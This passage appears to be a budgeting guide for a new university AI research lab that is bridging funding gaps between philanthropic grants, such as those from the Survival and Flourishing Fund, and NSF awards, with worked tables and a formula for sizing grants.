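Some labs have little choice but to start with philanthropic grants. NSF rarely funds universities outside the United States, and in fiscal 2026 it made very few awards in the social sciences, which matters to labs that study AI policy. A new lab may also need money before it has a record that would impress NSF's reviewers.

David Krueger's lab at the University of Cambridge was new and outside the United States. The Long-Term Future Fund's report on one round of grants, *May 2021* (2021), lists a grant of up to $200,000 for the lab's PhD students and computing. Krueger may have had other support, but the grant shows that a small fund can help start a lab.

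More recently, Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell got a $170,000 philanthropic grant that included a $40,000 Speculation Grant, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The lab therefore got less than a quarter of the money by the fast route, and the other $130,000 depended on the full round. The fund's list doesn't show whether Wang also had NSF money.

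The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the money as general support, which should leave Wang much freer than a grant for a single project would. But all of it came from the round's Fairness Track, whose three Recommenders concentrate on using AI to help people with little power. The six Recommenders on the Main Track gave the lab nothing. The fund changes its Recommenders every round and warns past winners that they may not win again, so a lab could do equally good work the next year and lose its funding.

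The money can also come with conditions. In the same 2025 round, a University of Toronto group working on language and AI safety was recommended for $101,000, but $51,000 of that was a matching pledge, which the fund pays only if other donors give too. A PI shouldn't promise a student a place based on such a pledge.

Philanthropic funders that look separate may depend on the same donor. If Jaan Tallinn gave less one year, both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons could shrink. Funders can also disappear, as the Long-Term Future Fund did five years after it supported Krueger's lab.

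### A lab with three months of money

In this invented example, a lab employs a postdoc and a PhD student, who together cost $17,500 a month before indirect costs. It has enough money for three months and submits a proposal to NSF today, on a target date.

The table shows how much money the lab needs to keep both people until NSF decides, and until the lab can use the award. It includes one month for NSF's grants office to process the award and the university to open an account.

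| NSF decides after | Gap before the decision | Cost | Gap before the money | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | $52,500 | 4 months | $70,000 |
| 9 months | 6 months | $105,000 | 7 months | $122,500 |
| 12 months | 9 months | $157,500 | 10 months | $175,000 |

Even if NSF meets its target, the extra month makes the gap a third more expensive, unless the university allows pre-award spending.

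Now suppose the lab also applies for a $90,000 philanthropic grant, which arrives just as the first three months of money run out.

| Indirect cost rate | Left for the two people | Months it covers | Lab runs out of money after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $90,000 | 5.1 | 8.1 months |
| 15% | $78,261 | 4.5 | 7.5 months |
| 60% | $56,250 | 3.2 | 6.2 months |

An on-time NSF award would be ready to spend after seven months. At a 15 per cent rate, the lab's grant lasts about two weeks longer than that. At 60 per cent, it runs out more than three weeks before the award is available, so the university's rate alone determines whether the plan works. If NSF takes nine months to decide, the grant is too small at any of these rates.

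The order of the applications matters even more. This table assumes a 15 per cent rate. It also assumes that NSF decides in six months, except in the second and last rows.

| What the lab does | NSF money arrives after | Time without money | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to both at once, and both say yes | 7 months | None | None |
| Applies to both at once, but NSF takes nine months | 10 months | 2.5 months | About $44,000 |
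| Applies to both at once, but the fast funder says no | 7 months | 4 months | $70,000 |
| Finishes a three-month pilot before applying to NSF | 16 months | 8.5 months | About $149,000 |
| Relies on philanthropy alone | Never | None, if it wins another $90,000 every 4.5 months | None |

The last row is harder to achieve than it looks, because the lab would need two or three such grants a year. If funders accepted 30 per cent of its applications, it would have to write about nine a year, each for a reasonably distinct project. With $150,000 grants it would need five or six applications, which is still a lot of work to support two people.

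An NSF award may not pay for both people permanently either. Employing them for three years at a university with a 60 per cent rate would require $1,008,000, slightly above the $1 million limit in NSF's main computing call. An award like Niekum's would cover them for only about 21 months. The lab should therefore include philanthropic money in its long-term budget, or plan for one of the two people to leave before the NSF project ends.

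### If NSF says no

So far we have assumed that NSF accepts the first proposal, but PIs submit an average of 2.3 proposals for each award. If our invented lab submitted them one after another and NSF took six months to review each, the reviews would take almost 14 months. Processing would add another month, leaving the lab without money for nearly a year, at a cost of about $206,500.

Real labs must submit a whole number of proposals, and they may have to wait for the next target date after a rejection. The table uses the dates in NSF's main computing call and assumes that NSF always decides in six months. The costs again exclude the three months the lab can cover with its own money.

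| NSF accepts the | First applies in February | Cost of the gap | First applies in September | Cost of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 7 months | $70,000 | 7 months | $70,000 |
| Second proposal | 14 months | $192,500 | 19 months | $280,000 |
| Third proposal | 26 months | $402,500 | 31 months | $490,000 |

A $90,000 grant makes little difference to a lab that needs three attempts to win an NSF award. A sensible department would not lend the lab $400,000 on the chance that it wins one two years later.

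The average of 2.3 is probably too optimistic for a lab to plan around. NSF funds 19 per cent of proposals, or fewer than one in five. The average looks better than that, probably because it leaves out PIs who never won an award. New PIs have particular reason to be careful, since according to NSF only 36 per cent of them received their first award on their first attempt in 2020.

PIs can avoid some of the delay by submitting two different proposals on the same date. If each has a 19 per cent chance, the lab has a 34 per cent chance of at least one award. A successful lab would have the money after seven months, rather than waiting 14 or 19 months for the result of a second attempt. But both proposals count towards the computing call's limit of two in 12 months, so the PI can't quickly resubmit either. Sending the second proposal to a different NSF call, or to a military funder if the subject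 fits, would avoid this.

### When to apply

The lab in the example applied to NSF too late. Without help, it needed at least seven months of money to last until an on-time award, and 13 months if the decision took a year. To get through one rejection, it needed 14 months if it first applied in February and 19 if it first applied in September. A PI should therefore start on the next NSF proposal when the current award still has at least a year and a half left, which may be only halfway through a three-year project.

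Three months is also tight for most fast funders, unless a Speculator acts at once. Five or six months would be much safer.

The university can also slow down the application. In 2025 the University of Southern California's *(CLOSED) Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-Process Grant* notice allowed only one application from the university. Researchers had to enter an internal competition by 28 March, five weeks before the fund's deadline of 2 May. Even when a fund accepts applications from several labs at one university, a PI should ask the research office whether it sets its own limit.

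### How much to ask for

The lab needs enough money to learn NSF's answer and still give its staff proper notice if the answer is no. The size of the philanthropic grant should be at least

(*D* + *N* − *M*) × *C* × (1 + *r*),

where *D* is the number of months NSF takes to decide, *N* is the notice period in months, *M* is the number of months the lab can already pay for, *C* is the monthly cost before indirect costs and *r* is the indirect cost rate. The notice period should be at least a month, so that the money also lasts through processing if NSF says yes.

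If both people in the example are entitled to two months' notice and NSF decides in six months, the lab needs (6 + 2 − 3) × $17,500 × 1.15, or $100,625. The $90,000 grant is about $10,600 too small. If NSF takes nine months, the lab needs $161,000, slightly more than the Transformative AI Fund typically gives.

A Speculation Grant might cover much less. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, the three groups whose money went directly to a university had received Speculation Grants of $30,000 to $40,000. At a 15 per cent rate, $40,000 would pay for the postdoc and the student for only two months. The lab would probably need a second grant, or could use the first to keep the postdoc while the student teaches.

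The formula gives the amount the lab needs, but needing the money doesn't make a good application. If the planned work is worth only $60,000, the lab should ask for $60,000 and look elsewhere for the rest.

### When to stop waiting

The PI should set a date in advance for deciding whether to keep both people. The date should fall one notice period before the money runs out. With the $90,000 grant at a 15 per cent rate, the money lasts about seven and a half months, so the lab has to decide after five and a half, two weeks before NSF is due to answer. With $100,625, the date falls at exactly six months, when NSF's answer is due.

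If NSF rejects the proposal on that date, the next award is at least eight months away. The lab has two months of money left, so it would need to cover at least six more months, at a cost of at least $105,000. Unless another funder has already agreed to help, the PI should give notice or find the student a teaching post straight away, without waiting for the outcome of the resubmission.

Silence from NSF is harder to interpret. The PI can ask the program officer whether he or she has recommended the proposal. If so, the department may reasonably risk a month or two of salary. If the panel hasn't met yet, the lab could be waiting for several more months and should act as if the answer were no.

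The lab should tell the postdoc and the student the date of its decision at the start, since uncertainty may be part of why people leave during funding gaps. A postdoc who knows in January that the lab will decide in June can apply for other jobs in the spring and still stay if the money comes.
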